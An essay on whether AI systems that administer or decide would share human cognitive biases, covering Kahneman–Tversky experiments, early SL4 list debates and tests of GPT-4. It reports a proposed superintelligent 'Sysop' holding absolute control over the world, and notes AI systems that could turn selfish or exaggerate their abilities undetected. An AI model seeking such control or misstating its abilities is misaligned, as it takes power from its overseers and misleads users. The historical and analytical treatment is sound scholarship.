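# Whether an AI that administers or decides would share human cognitive biases

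## The question and where it came from

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgements or choices from a stated standard of correct reasoning. Psychologists have documented dozens of them in people, including trained professionals. The question here is whether an artificial intelligence would have them too if it ran an organisation, designed machinery or decided applications. A small circle of writers was debating a similar question around 2000, when nobody had a machine to test, but researchers can now test working systems.

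### Heuristics, biases and noise

The modern study of these errors goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two Israeli psychologists who published "Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases" in the journal *Science* in 1974. They argued that people estimating a probability or a quantity usually rely on heuristics, which are shortcuts for judging or choosing that take less information or computation than a full analysis. Tversky and Kahneman compared this with the way the eye judges distance. Sharply outlined things look nearer than blurred ones, and this rule usually works because distant things do look less sharp. In haze, though, people overestimate the distance to a hill, and in very clear air they underestimate it. Because these errors come from the rule itself, an experimenter can predict their direction.

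One of the effects in the 1974 paper was anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls a later estimate towards it. The experimenters rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, spun it in front of their subjects, and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65.

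Later work added many more biases. A framing effect occurs when describing the same options differently changes what people choose. Telling patients that an operation has a 10 per cent mortality rate puts more of them off than telling them it has a 90 per cent survival rate (phrasings from Mind Matters, 2025), though both state the same fact. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already spent on it. Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, showed it in 1976 with business students playing a company's finance officer. Students who had chosen which division would get research money, and then learned that it was doing badly, gave it more in the next round than students who believed a predecessor had made the choice.

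Noise is error that scatters judgements of the same case in no consistent direction. For example, two judges may pass very different sentences on identical facts, or one judge might have been harsher on a Monday. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased, while one that is right on average but varies by two kilos either way is noisy.

Calling any of these answers an error requires a normative standard, meaning the rule (a law of probability, say) against which the answer counts as wrong. Critics dispute some of the standards, and the article in Mind Matters objects to the picture of rationality behind the whole programme. Read the Sequences, a site that hosts essays on rationality, defines a cognitive bias as a systematic way in which a person's "innate patterns of thought" fall short of truth or of some other attainable goal. Taken strictly, "innate" would exclude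 a machine by definition. The definition at the head of this section leaves the word out and requires only that the answers depart systematically from the standard.

Researchers now mostly test language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks.

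### The SL4 list and the Sysop

The earlier argument took place on internet mailing lists. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on one of them, SL4, to 6 February 2000, and says the list covered transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits), superintelligent AI and risks to human existence. SL4 stood for "Shock Level Four", the top level of a scale on which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, ranked future technologies by how much they unsettle people. According to the Foresight Institute's notice of the scale, readers found their place on it by asking which level they could face with "calm acceptance".

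An early subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from the Extropians list, an older transhumanist forum, so that people could discuss the most shocking material coherently. One of SL4's big topics was whether a machine with general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. SL4 was also moderated more strictly, and Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list. He wrote on both lists, and the dispute over the Sysop took place on both.

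"Sysop" was short for "system operator", the person who ran a shared computer and controlled what its users could do. In this circle it meant a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, that would administer the physical world in the same way. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) gives a first-hand recollection of Yudkowsky proposing an AI with absolute control that would enforce safety and prevent rogue AIs, at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001 with five people attending. The recollection is a critic's and more than twenty years old, but the idea's supporters described much the same thing at the time.

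Brian Atkins, one of those supporters, argued on the Extropians list in August 2001 that somebody must eventually have control over matter. He said a single malicious agent with nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could kill everyone, and asked what stable outcome was possible besides a Sysop or total death. His opponent replied, in a message headed "Re: Sysops and enlightened despots", that stable states are dead states, and that a civilisation might keep suffering disasters and developing countermeasures to them.

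Yudkowsky (2001) rejected the idea that a Sysop would be programmed for the post. Replying to a correspondent who worried that a Sysop might mutate over the ages and need correcting, he said it would be a Friendly superintelligence that had come to its own decision. By "Friendly" he meant reliably benevolent towards people. He did not have the same trust in human candidates. When an opponent asked in March 2000, in effect, why he should not hold the post himself, Yudkowsky replied in "Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky" that he could not see the opponent's source code and almost certainly would not trust it if he could.

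### The Earthweb thread

In September 2000 Yudkowsky defended the Sysop against a rival, the "Earthweb", named after Marc Stiegler's 1999 novel. The Earthweb would join human minds through markets and reputation systems so that the whole could decide better than its members. On 17 September he forwarded a discussion of it from a smaller list, transadmin, to the Extropians list. In "Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin", Yudkowsky (2000) granted that the Earthweb could be faster than an individual and know vastly more, but argued that each thought in it would still have to fit inside one human mind.

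Alex Bokov (2000) argued for the Earthweb. He agreed that an AI of the sort Yudkowsky had in mind could do everything the Earthweb could and more. But he thought the Earthweb would be easier to achieve, would be friendly to human goals by definition, and might be enough to prevent a runaway technological disaster.

Yudkowsky (2000) replied on 19 September in "Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin", denying that a system made of people is friendly by definition. He wrote that the Earthweb is only as friendly as it is smart, because a well-meaning body can still make stupid mistakes, especially when an emotionally charged issue first comes up. He expected the first versions to amount to six billion people shouting their prejudices. He had no confidence in any decision process with humans as its "sole intelligent components", but some confidence that the alternative, a Sysop, would be "far too smart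 to make certain mistakes" if it were well built.

Bokov had also asked why enforcement should matter to the comparison, since a general control system for matter could carry out a human consensus as easily as an AI's will. Yudkowsky answered that such a system would itself need superintelligence, and that it was too much power for any human or group. He added that corruption wasn't the main worry, because even benevolent people, himself included, "are just not that smart".

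The claim about the Sysop is more modest than its tone suggests. It expresses only some confidence that a well-built machine would avoid certain mistakes, which Yudkowsky does not list. He also compares human institutions as they are with an ideal machine, and a defender of the Earthweb could reply that a well-built human institution avoids certain mistakes too. The argument depends on the assumption that more intelligence leads to fewer mistakes. This is reasonable if people err because they are not clever enough. It is much weaker if any mind that has to take shortcuts will make some errors, or if builders can pass their own errors on to what they build. The message does leave people the role of managing the period before superintelligence, since there was nobody else to do it.

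Others on the thread were unpersuaded. Eugene Leitl (2000) asked how anyone could predict how such a mind would grow as its complexity exploded, let alone guarantee that it would keep to a set of constraints. Yudkowsky (2000) said that he did not propose to predict it and that "commonsense arguments are enough". Either the AI is friendly, he argued, or it isn't, or he has failed to understand what is going on. Samantha Atkins (2000) found the arguments so far neither commonsensical nor fully convincing. A few days later she added that an intelligence built on human minds would be more likely to understand human beings. Yudkowsky (2000) replied on 23 September that her ideas about empathy were "flat wrong". He wrote that a programmer has to think like the AI to empathise with it, but that the reverse is not true, because the two have different cognitive architectures.

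Matt Gingell's doubts come closest to the subject of bias. He posted them more than seven hours before the message about the well-built Sysop, so they answer earlier remarks. Gingell (2000) observed that he has built-in drives and reacts badly when he suspects somebody of using them to steer him. If builders relied on an AI's built-in friendliness, an AI with the same wariness might come to resent that friendliness. An AI without that wariness would be no better, since "a Sysop unwary of manipulation is dangerously worse than useless". He drew a parallel with genes, which in effect leave control to a brain because they are too slow and stupid to secure their own welfare. The brain then learns to examine its inborn motives and ignore them, and it becomes good at finding well thought-out reasons for doing very stupid things.

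Gingell's other doubt was about errors that no human makes. Yudkowsky had conceded that random faults could strike a Sysop, much as heat disturbs very small machinery, but thought engineers could make them as rare as they liked. He called parasitic ideas and mental illness "definitely problems of the human level" and denied that a mind above that level would have them. Gingell accepted the point about random faults but asked what the Sysop's equivalent would be of getting a song stuck in one's head. He suggested that if thoughts inside the machine compete for its attention, some may spread because they are good at spreading, at the expense of the whole. Introspection might not clear them out, because each act of self-inspection could start more processes than it stops. He had no evidence for this, and there could have been none in 2000.

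### Doubts on SL4

By December 2001 the argument had reached SL4 itself. Brian Atkins had written there that a Sysop would be worth having even if it prevented only 10 per cent of bad events. Jeff Bone, a subscriber who wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, replied in "Re: Sysop yet again" (Bone, 2001) that it was "quixotic" to give a rational agent the goal of eliminating involuntary risk. He saw reducing risk within a limited scope as a different matter. He argued that a Sysop would have to simulate the world in fine detail to warn people of disasters in time, and that physics limits how accurate a simulation can be. He also cited an actuary's estimate that people freed from disease, old age and violence would still live only about 600 years on average, because accidents would kill them.

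None of that is cognitive bias, because a forecaster who lacks information will often be wrong, but not in any particular direction. Two of Bone's other points are relevant to bias. He wrote that the concerns people imagine a Friendly Sysop having rest on the values and assumptions people hold today, which suggests one way human error could get into a machine that isn't human. He also thought that "safe" was a subjective value judgement and that "most perfect universe" was perhaps beyond any definition everyone could accept. If so, people will disagree about whether the administrator has erred at all.

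The Sysop's defenders pointed to a bias in the people judging the machine. That month, a contributor to the Extropians list argued in "Re: The Politics of Dancing" that people instinctively see any powerful mind as a tribal chief and expect it to give orders, though a nonhuman mind might not want to. In the same discussion Yudkowsky, plainly tired of the quarrel, wrote, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked."

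Yudkowsky continued to distrust human institutions after the scenario, and on 29 May 2003 he criticised elected ones in an SL4 thread about the safety plans of his Singularity Institute. In "Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis", Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that Congress is "not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that this makes it dangerous. In his view, democracy gives an institution faith in itself and an illusion of infallibility, and people who hold a mandate from the voters lack the humility that the arrival of superintelligence would demand. His complaint is that office-holders are overconfident, which is one of the standard biases in psychology. It would favour a machine only if the machine were better at knowing how little it knew, and he gives no argument on that point in the passage.

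Posters on SL4 referred to the psychological research on bias by name in August 2006, while arguing about the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. In "Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", Yudkowsky told an opponent to read "Judgment Under Uncertainty". His draft chapter from the same month, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), applied the research to people who think about catastrophe.

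### Three questions in one

These writers were arguing about whom to trust with enormous power, and they expressed views about error along the way. None of them asked outright whether an artificial engineer or administrator would escape the biases of a human one. The note *ai and folly* (1995) had already suggested that any finite intelligence must select what it attends to, and that we should therefore expect artificial minds to show a "natural" folly like ours.

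The launch of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, later prompted a member of the public to put the question to Kahneman more precisely than anyone on the lists had. In *[LINK]: Interview with Daniel Kahneman*, he asked whether such systems would develop the same foibles as people, behave like the rational agents of older theory, or show new quirks arising from their own architecture. He expected "emergent weirdness", and Kahneman thought that was likely.

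The question has three parts. Would an AI share human biases, so that the same irrelevant influences shift its answers in the same direction? Would it have other biases, which psychologists haven't catalogued because humans don't show them? And would it make fewer errors than people overall, counting both bias and noise?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose every claim at an insurance office is worth £10,000. The human assessors undervalue claims by £1,000 on average, and their valuations have a standard deviation of £2,000. Their average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation, which is 1 million plus 4 million, or 5 million. A program that undervalues every claim by exactly £1,000 has the same bias as the assessors, but its squared error is 1 million, a fifth of theirs. If another program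 overvalues every claim by £2,500, its squared error is 6.25 million, which is worse than the assessors' even though it does not share their bias.

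## When an answer counts as a biased one

Sometimes an answer is wrong because it contradicts a fact, such as the share of United Nations members that are African. Often there is no such fact. For example, two doctors who know different things about a patient can reasonably give different probabilities of a relapse. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) pointed out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the laws of probability limit how one person's estimates can fit together but don't determine what each doctor's estimate should be. A doctor who gives a relapse a 30 per cent chance therefore has to give no relapse 70 per cent. An experimenter can check this consistency without knowing anything about the patient.

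### Things that look like bias

A biased answer is hard to tell from an uninformed one when the question supplies an idea. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and averaged 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations, and averaged 0.47 per cent, although two events together cannot be more probable than one alone. But the second group had read about a possible cause that the first may not have thought of.

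A gap like that can appear between groups that both reason well. If we ask one group whether 8,051 has a factor between 80 and 90, and another whether 8,051 is 83 times 97, the second group will be more confident because anyone can check the multiplication in a minute. They will be more confident even though their claim implies the vaguer one. We cannot tell from the Istanbul figures alone whether the forecasters were reasoning well or were biased. The figures would point to bias if forecasters' estimates for plain outcomes were too low across a large set of events that nobody had picked for having an overlooked cause.

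A respondent may also answer a different question from the one the experimenter meant. In an earlier study, most of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects thought a description more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. This is a fallacy if "teacher" includes physical education teachers, but people may use the word to mean someone in a classroom, much as they say "animal" and leave out insects. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that they could not tell whether the answer reflected a fallacy or a misunderstanding.

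Differences in values can also make a sound choice look biased. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest sees one chocolate éclair left on the tray and takes nothing, because somebody else has not had dessert. If there had been another pastry beside it, she would have taken the éclair. This breaks a common rule of consistent choice, that adding an option should not reverse a preference between two others. But she has made no mistake, because taking the last pastry is a different act from taking one of two. It is hard to know when to stop accepting such explanations, because an ingenious defender can redescribe the options to make any choice consistent.

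In public debate about AI, "bias" usually means prejudice against a group of people, and the standard is fairness. Suppose that 4 per cent of insurance claims from Northtown and 2 per cent of those from Southtown are fraudulent, and that a program assesses one claim from each town, otherwise identical. The laws of probability require it to rate the Northtown claim as more likely to be fraudulent, but a rule against penalising people for where they live requires it to treat the claims alike, so any answer it gives will violate one of these standards.

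Statisticians call an estimator biased if its average result differs from the true value, and sometimes they prefer a biased one. Suppose that people's true abilities follow a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and that a test measures each person with random error of the same size. If someone scores 130, the best estimate of her ability is 115, halfway back to the average. For people whose true ability is 130, this method gives estimates that are 15 points too low on average. Across everybody, though, it halves the average squared error, from 100 with raw scores to 50. Pulling an estimate towards 100 resembles anchoring, but the population average is evidence about her ability, whereas the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel had no bearing on the question about Africa.

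### The Linda problem

Much of the argument over standards has been about a fictional woman named Linda. Tversky and Kahneman described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller.

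The standard here is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the extra detail cannot make the description more probable. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students had judged how well each description fitted Linda and had given that as the probability. They called this shortcut representativeness. When they left out the character sketch and described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everybody obeyed the rule. Training in statistics helped, but 36 per cent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses broke it.

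### The quarrel on SL4

Yudkowsky posted an account of the Linda experiment to SL4 in May 2006. Loosemore (2006) replied on 3 May, in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, that ordinary listeners fill in what a speaker leaves out. If they see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", they will probably take the first option to mean a bank teller who is not active in the movement. On that reading, neither group contains the other, so the conjunction rule does not apply and the popular answer is sensible. He said a speaker who wanted the strict reading would normally add that Linda might or might not be a feminist.

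Loosemore also argued more broadly that people do badly at strict probability because their minds are busy with more complex work, such as interpreting incomplete questions, and that the mechanisms for that work are usually more useful. He warned that a researcher building an artificial mind, if convinced that thought ought to consist of probability judgements, might dismiss human methods as irrational and fail to notice that they could be more powerful.

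Yudkowsky replied that this was an old hypothesis that experiments had repeatedly refuted. When the dispute resumed in August, he added that biases reveal that a heuristic is being used, and that their particular form shows how it must work. He agreed that judging by representativeness often gives useful results. Loosemore was apparently not persuaded, and reposted his original argument the next day in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*.

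The two men disagreed less than they seemed to about whether mental shortcuts are useful. Tversky and Kahneman had already written that the same mechanisms produce both valid and invalid judgements, and that they meant "fallacy" as a psychological hypothesis rather than a term of abuse. A shortcut can be very useful and still give the wrong answer about Linda. Whether the answer is wrong depends on how people read the question, which experimenters can test.

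Tversky and Kahneman had already tested wording very close to what Loosemore asked for. They gave 75 students an option saying that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The figure had been 82 per cent with the plain wording and the same rating scale, so most of the effect remained under the clearer wording.

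They also offered 60 students a choice of bets, with $10 to win if the chosen statement about Linda was true, and 56 per cent bet on the feminist bank teller. This is weaker evidence against Loosemore than it looks, because somebody who takes "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist" would sensibly place the same bet. The bet does test whether people had misunderstood "probable", since it doesn't use the word.

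The best evidence on Yudkowsky's side comes from doctors. Tversky and Kahneman had 103 physicians rank possible symptoms by likelihood for patients such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and reminded them that a patient could have several symptoms at once. On average, 91 per cent ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians questioned afterwards, 60 said they had taken a listed symptom to be one among others rather than the patient's only one.

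Another way to rule out Loosemore's reading is to show the two statements to different people. Yudkowsky's later essay *Conjunction Fallacy* makes this point about the Istanbul forecasters, none of whom could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension but no invasion". Loosemore had anticipated this objection when he discussed a similar experiment. Students gave a deadly flood in North America an average probability of 2.2 per cent, and other students gave a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake 3.1 per cent. Loosemore granted that none of them could have read an unstated meaning into the question. He suggested instead that the lower estimate came from ignorance, because the students who read only about a flood never thought of earthquakes, but he called this an untested possibility.

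So Yudkowsky was right that psychologists had tested Loosemore's reading, but he overstated the result. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed the later experiments and found estimates that 20 to 50 per cent of participants read "bank teller" as Loosemore described. In one experiment, Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people what they thought the phrase meant. Thirty-two had broken the conjunction rule, but only 16 of those had understood "bank teller" in the strict sense. Only 26 per cent of the whole group were therefore clearly in error, far below 85 per cent.

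### The die with four green faces

Tversky and Kahneman had another problem with no Linda in it. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and somebody will roll it 20 times. The subject picks one of three sequences and wins $25 if it turns up on successive rolls:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent picked GRGRRR. But GRGRRR is just RGRRR with a G in front. Any series of rolls that contains GRGRRR also contains RGRRR, so GRGRRR can never win when RGRRR loses. The probabilities, counting from any given roll, are

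P(RGRRR) = (2/3) × (1/3)⁴ = 2/243 = 6/729

P(GRGRRR) = (2/3)² × (1/3)⁴ = 4/729

The extra G multiplies the chance by 2/3. It also makes the sequence look more like the die, since a third of its letters are green instead of a fifth, and this seems to have attracted people.

Loosemore tried the problem during the August quarrel and picked GRGRRR. He said he was rushing, failed to notice that RGRRR was shorter, and compared the proportions of Gs and Rs. Yudkowsky quoted this account and pointed out that comparing the proportions is precisely what psychologists mean by judging by representativeness. Loosemore had told the story to show that there are better explanations than stupidity for such an answer, and he was probably right, but GRGRRR was still the worse bet.

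The one serious defence of the popular answer is Macdonald's suggestion, cited by Hertwig and Gigerenzer, that people may think they are betting on the number of greens and reds, in any order. On this reading GRGRRR is the right choice, because the chance of two greens and four reds in six rolls is 0.082, compared with 0.041 for one green and four reds in five rolls. But the instructions used the words "sequence" and "successive rolls". Tversky and Kahneman also showed 88 students two arguments, one for RGRRR because GRGRRR contains it and one for GRGRRR because its proportions are closer to the die's. Seventy-six per cent accepted the argument for RGRRR. That argument fails if only the numbers count, because six rolls such as RGGRRR have the right numbers for GRGRRR but contain no five successive rolls with the right numbers for RGRRR. So most of the students were ready to treat the bet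 as being about order once somebody spelled it out, although spelling it out may have changed how they read it.

### What people mean by "probable"

In his August message, Yudkowsky mentioned the "fast and frugal" school of psychologists, who emphasise why such shortcuts evolved. He did not mention that Gerd Gigerenzer, the school's best-known member, denied that the usual answer about Linda was an error.

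Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "credible", and that people have to work out which one a speaker intends. They rely on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that listeners assume a speaker's remarks are relevant. If the Linda question asks for a mathematical probability, the description of her is irrelevant, because the conjunction rule is enough to answer it. Listeners therefore look for a meaning that makes the description relevant. To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Fifteen of the 18 had broken the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 offered no mathematical meaning.

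The researchers then described 200 women who resembled Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in another. In their experiments with the usual wording, between 82 and 88 per cent had broken it. They attributed about 30 percentage points of this drop to asking for estimates instead of a ranking. To find out what caused the rest, they kept the 200 women but asked for the "probability" that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller. Sixty-seven per cent broke the rule. When they asked "how many" without giving the size of the group, only 16 per cent did. They concluded that the word "probability" caused most of the errors.

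Tversky and Kahneman had found the same effect in 1983 and explained it differently. They asked students about a health survey of men in British Columbia. When they asked for percentages, 65 per cent of the students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25 per cent did. They argued that thinking of individual people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other.

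Most of the students broke the rule even when asked for percentages, which is awkward for Hertwig and Gigerenzer because they count "percentage" as a mathematical meaning. Tversky and Kahneman asked a separate group what percentage of the over-55s had had a heart attack, and the average answer was 59 per cent. The rule-breakers' average had been 45 per cent, so they had not simply answered that question instead.

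Hertwig and Gigerenzer show that the 85 per cent figure is a poor measure of how badly people reason. But the meaning of "probable" does not explain the error that remains in the die and health survey problems. As Tversky and Kahneman observed, physicians and judges seldom meet problems laid out so that the overlap is obvious.

### Dorst's argument from a chatbot

In *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst defended human rationality by testing OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, for errors that psychologists had taken as signs that people do not reason with probabilities. GPT-4 correctly picked the larger of two American cities in 18 of 34 pairs (53 per cent), but its stated confidence averaged 73 per cent. When it made up coin tosses, heads and tails alternated 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent when people invent tosses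 and 50 per cent for a fair coin.

Dorst also gave GPT-4 a series of marbles drawn from a bag that was either mostly red or mostly green. The series had ten of each colour, so its final confidence that the bag was mostly red should have been 50 per cent. It was 61.5 per cent when the early marbles were red and 35 per cent when they were green. GPT-4 recognised the Linda problem in roughly the original wording and got it right, but it made the conjunction error when Dorst changed the story slightly.

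Dorst cautiously concluded that a probabilistic, highly optimised system can make these errors, so the same errors in people are poor evidence that human minds are not probabilistic. He also suggested, more radically, that the "errors" might be signs of rationality. He called all of this speculative and asked readers to try variations.

Dorst's argument works only if GPT-4 is probabilistic in the relevant sense. GPT-4 assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and these can be consistent even when its statements about Linda are not. The words "Linda is a bank teller" also begin the longer sentence about the feminist bank teller, so a language model can never give the longer string of words a higher probability than the shorter one. Its text probabilities therefore obey the conjunction rule, but it may still write that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller. Dorst's cautious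 conclusion still holds, but only in a weak form: breaking the rule in one's answers does not prove that one has no consistent underlying probabilities.

The argument also depends on GPT-4 doing more than copying humans, because agreement that comes from copying is no evidence that an answer is right. Dorst replied that a mere imitator would be about as clever as the average internet user, and GPT-4 did far better than that on standard exams. One commenter objected that language models learn to predict particular writers in particular contexts, so the average is the wrong comparison. Dorst then asked why GPT-4 would learn the correct answers to law school admission questions but not the correct answer about Linda, when its training text contained both.

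That is a fair challenge, but his own trials suggest a partial answer. GPT-4 had apparently learned the correct answer about Linda, since it gave that answer when it recognised the puzzle, but it failed to apply the rule to a story it did not recognise. A model could do this if it had learned both the solution to a famous puzzle and the ordinary human response to everything that merely resembles it.

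Even if GPT-4 had reached its answers independently, being good at most things would not make it right about the Linda problem. We know it did well on exams because its answers matched a standard, and its Linda answer was wrong by the standard for that problem. Dorst's radical conclusion would need a separate argument that the errors are worth accepting for the sake of something else, and GPT-4's exam results do not provide one.

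### What a test of a machine has to settle

Loosemore's objection applies to machines too, since a language model learns the word "probable" from people who use it loosely. An experimenter therefore has to make the meaning clear in the question, for example by asking for a count or adding "whether or not she is a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman called a judgement a fallacy when most people who made it would accept, after an explanation, that they had made a real error and should have known better. Applying that test to a machine is less helpful than clarifying the question, because a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says would admit to an error whether or not it had made one.

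The question also needs to make clear what the answer is for. Tversky and Kahneman allowed that "feminist bank teller" could be the better reply if somebody asked what Linda was doing these days, because it is more informative and still fairly likely to be true. A chatbot trained to be helpful might likewise favor the more informative answer when asked about probability. The experimenter can prevent this by stating how the answer will be scored, as a bet does. The chatbot also needs the same relevant information in every version of the question, or a difference between its answers may be reasonable.

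The choice of questions matters just as much. Dorst pointed out to a commenter that one can make any reasoner short of omniscience look overconfident by testing it only on false claims that it thinks more likely than not, because it will score zero. One wording is also never enough. *Don't bet with ChatGPT* (The Conversation, 2023) describes a language model that researchers taught to choose fairly sensibly between bets on coins. Its performance fell by more than 25 per cent when they replaced the coins with cards or dice. The drop shows that the model had not learned a general rule for betting. To show a bias, the experimenter would also have to find that its wrong answers erred in the same direction with coins, cards and dice.

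## The argument that a designed mind would lack human biases

Before anyone had a machine to question, the case that it would escape human biases rested on reasoning about where those biases come from. The case has four steps:

1. Human biases have particular causes. Some come from mental shortcuts that suited the conditions our ancestors lived in, and others from flattering beliefs that helped people win status.
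2. A designed mind need not contain those causes.
3. Nothing else would produce the same errors in it.
4. If costly errors remained anyway, a mind able to inspect and change itself would remove them.

Yudkowsky supplied much of the reasoning for the first three steps, and Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, did the same for the last, self-repair. The first three imply only that a designed mind would not share human biases, and it could still have others. Self-repair would apply to errors of every kind, so it is the most important step for anyone who expects a machine administrator to make fewer mistakes than a human one.

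### How people came by their biases

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, compared human and machine psychology by asking what would happen if somebody punched an AI in the nose. A person who is punched feels a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist without working out whether hitting back will do any good. Hitting back helped our ancestors because people are less likely to attack somebody who retaliates, but a person can retaliate without knowing this.

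Yudkowsky gave two reasons why people retaliate by instinct rather than by reasoning. The instinct evolved long before general intelligence. Neurons are also slow, at about 200 steps a second, so a brain has time for very few steps in a row and has to rely on responses prepared in advance. These responses are heuristics, and they misfire in situations they did not evolve for. For example, a man might punch a vending machine for keeping his money, even though he cannot deter it.

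Yudkowsky gives flattering beliefs a different origin. He imagined four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe twenty thousand years ago. The first says openly that he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anybody else. The third shares that aim, and honestly but wrongly believes he would do far better than his rivals. The fourth wants the perks and lies about how good she would be. Nobody has a reason to back the first, the second has nothing special to promise, and the rest of the tribe have evolved to spot liars like the fourth, so the third wins. Over many generations, contests like this would favour people who sincerely overrate themselves.

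No one observed the ancestral contests for power, so this evolutionary explanation is a plausible conjecture. Even if it is right, it could explain only some biases, such as people's tendency to overrate their own abilities. Anchoring and the conjunction fallacy would not have helped anyone gain power, so they would have to come from shortcuts that used to work well enough. Shortcuts that save effort may be just as useful to a designed mind, because its computation is also limited. That limit is the main objection to the claim that only human evolution would produce the same errors.

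### What a designed mind would start without

Yudkowsky supports the second step by arguing that instincts are complicated mechanisms with many working parts, and that such mechanisms do not appear in source code by accident. In his example, an inexperienced AI that was punched would probably conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. A slightly more experienced one might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself from time to time. To invent retaliation, the AI would have to work out that the human intended damage, that the target was the AI as a whole and not, say, its memory chips, and that people change their behaviour for fear of being hit back.

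An AI that worked all this out might then give itself an instinct to hit back, to save time. Yudkowsky thought it would have little reason to, because a processor running at two billion steps a second would respond perhaps 0.01 per cent faster, or at most 1 per cent, and the AI would lose the ability to hold back when hitting back was a mistake. He conceded in a footnote that an extra step adds significant time when a program repeats it inside a loop. The time saved is therefore small for a single decision about a punch, but it could be large for a planner that compares millions of possible schedules.

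He made a similar argument about self-serving beliefs. An artificial mind, he wrote, is as likely to start slanting its beliefs in favour of a tadpole as in favour of itself. He qualified this by saying that a malfunction is more likely to affect something inside the machine, such as a counter that records its successes, than a tadpole. But he saw no reason for a fault that favoured the machine to be more likely to take hold than any other.

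Developers could recreate the human tendency by breeding AIs in competition, but Yudkowsky thought the AIs would have to be able to compete and cooperate, and to lie and tell the truth. They would also need something like a face, meaning outward signs that show how far a speaker believes what he is saying and that are hard to fake. He thought this could not happen by accident.

Competition between AI developers may supply some of this selection pressure. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the view of Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that AI systems already undergo natural selection because corporations and armed forces compete. Hendrycks expects this to make them selfish, but selfish behaviour doesn't require a false belief. Competition would produce sincere self-flattery only if all three of Yudkowsky's conditions held, and rival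 AI products have no face that could give away a lie. If customers can't tell when a program is exaggerating its abilities, one with an accurate private estimate can exaggerate as successfully as one that believes its own claims. That might change if developers learned to read programs' beliefs from their internal workings and discarded those that lied, because a program that sincerely overrated itself would pass.

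Human designers could also introduce biases. A commenter on Yudkowsky's later essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) pointed out that corrupted humans program the AIs and asked whether anyone could check all the source code. Another reader answered that programmers were unlikely to deliberately build in the human weakness for power, but likely to deliberately build in "our faulty cached wisdom" because they would mistake it for wisdom.

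The argument does not establish that the machines people actually build will lack human biases. A designed mind need not contain the causes of those biases, since nothing forces a programmer to build in tribal politics, but it might still contain the same errors for other reasons. The main objection is that language models learn from text written by people, who already have the biases.

### Whether power would corrupt a machine

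*Ends Don't Justify Means* applies the evolutionary account to a weakness that is especially worrying in an administrator. Yudkowsky argued that people evolved to seize power sincerely believing they are acting for the good of the tribe, and then to use it to benefit themselves, as their successful ancestors did. Someone's sense that seizing power is righteous is therefore poor evidence that the tribe would benefit. The person cannot easily see this, because the same brain produces the biased impression and judges it, and the impression looks like a plain fact about the world. Yudkowsky's remedy was a flat rule against cheating to seize power, even for the good of the tribe.

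He thought a Friendly AI would not need the rule, because the tendency to be corrupted by power is "a specific biological adaptation" that would not appear in the AI's code.

The right rule depends on which way a mind errs. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. They would need a rule to go ahead even when an act seems to hurt the tribe, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using somebody else's oxygen. If a machine had the same bias, a safeguard written for human officials would make its errors worse.

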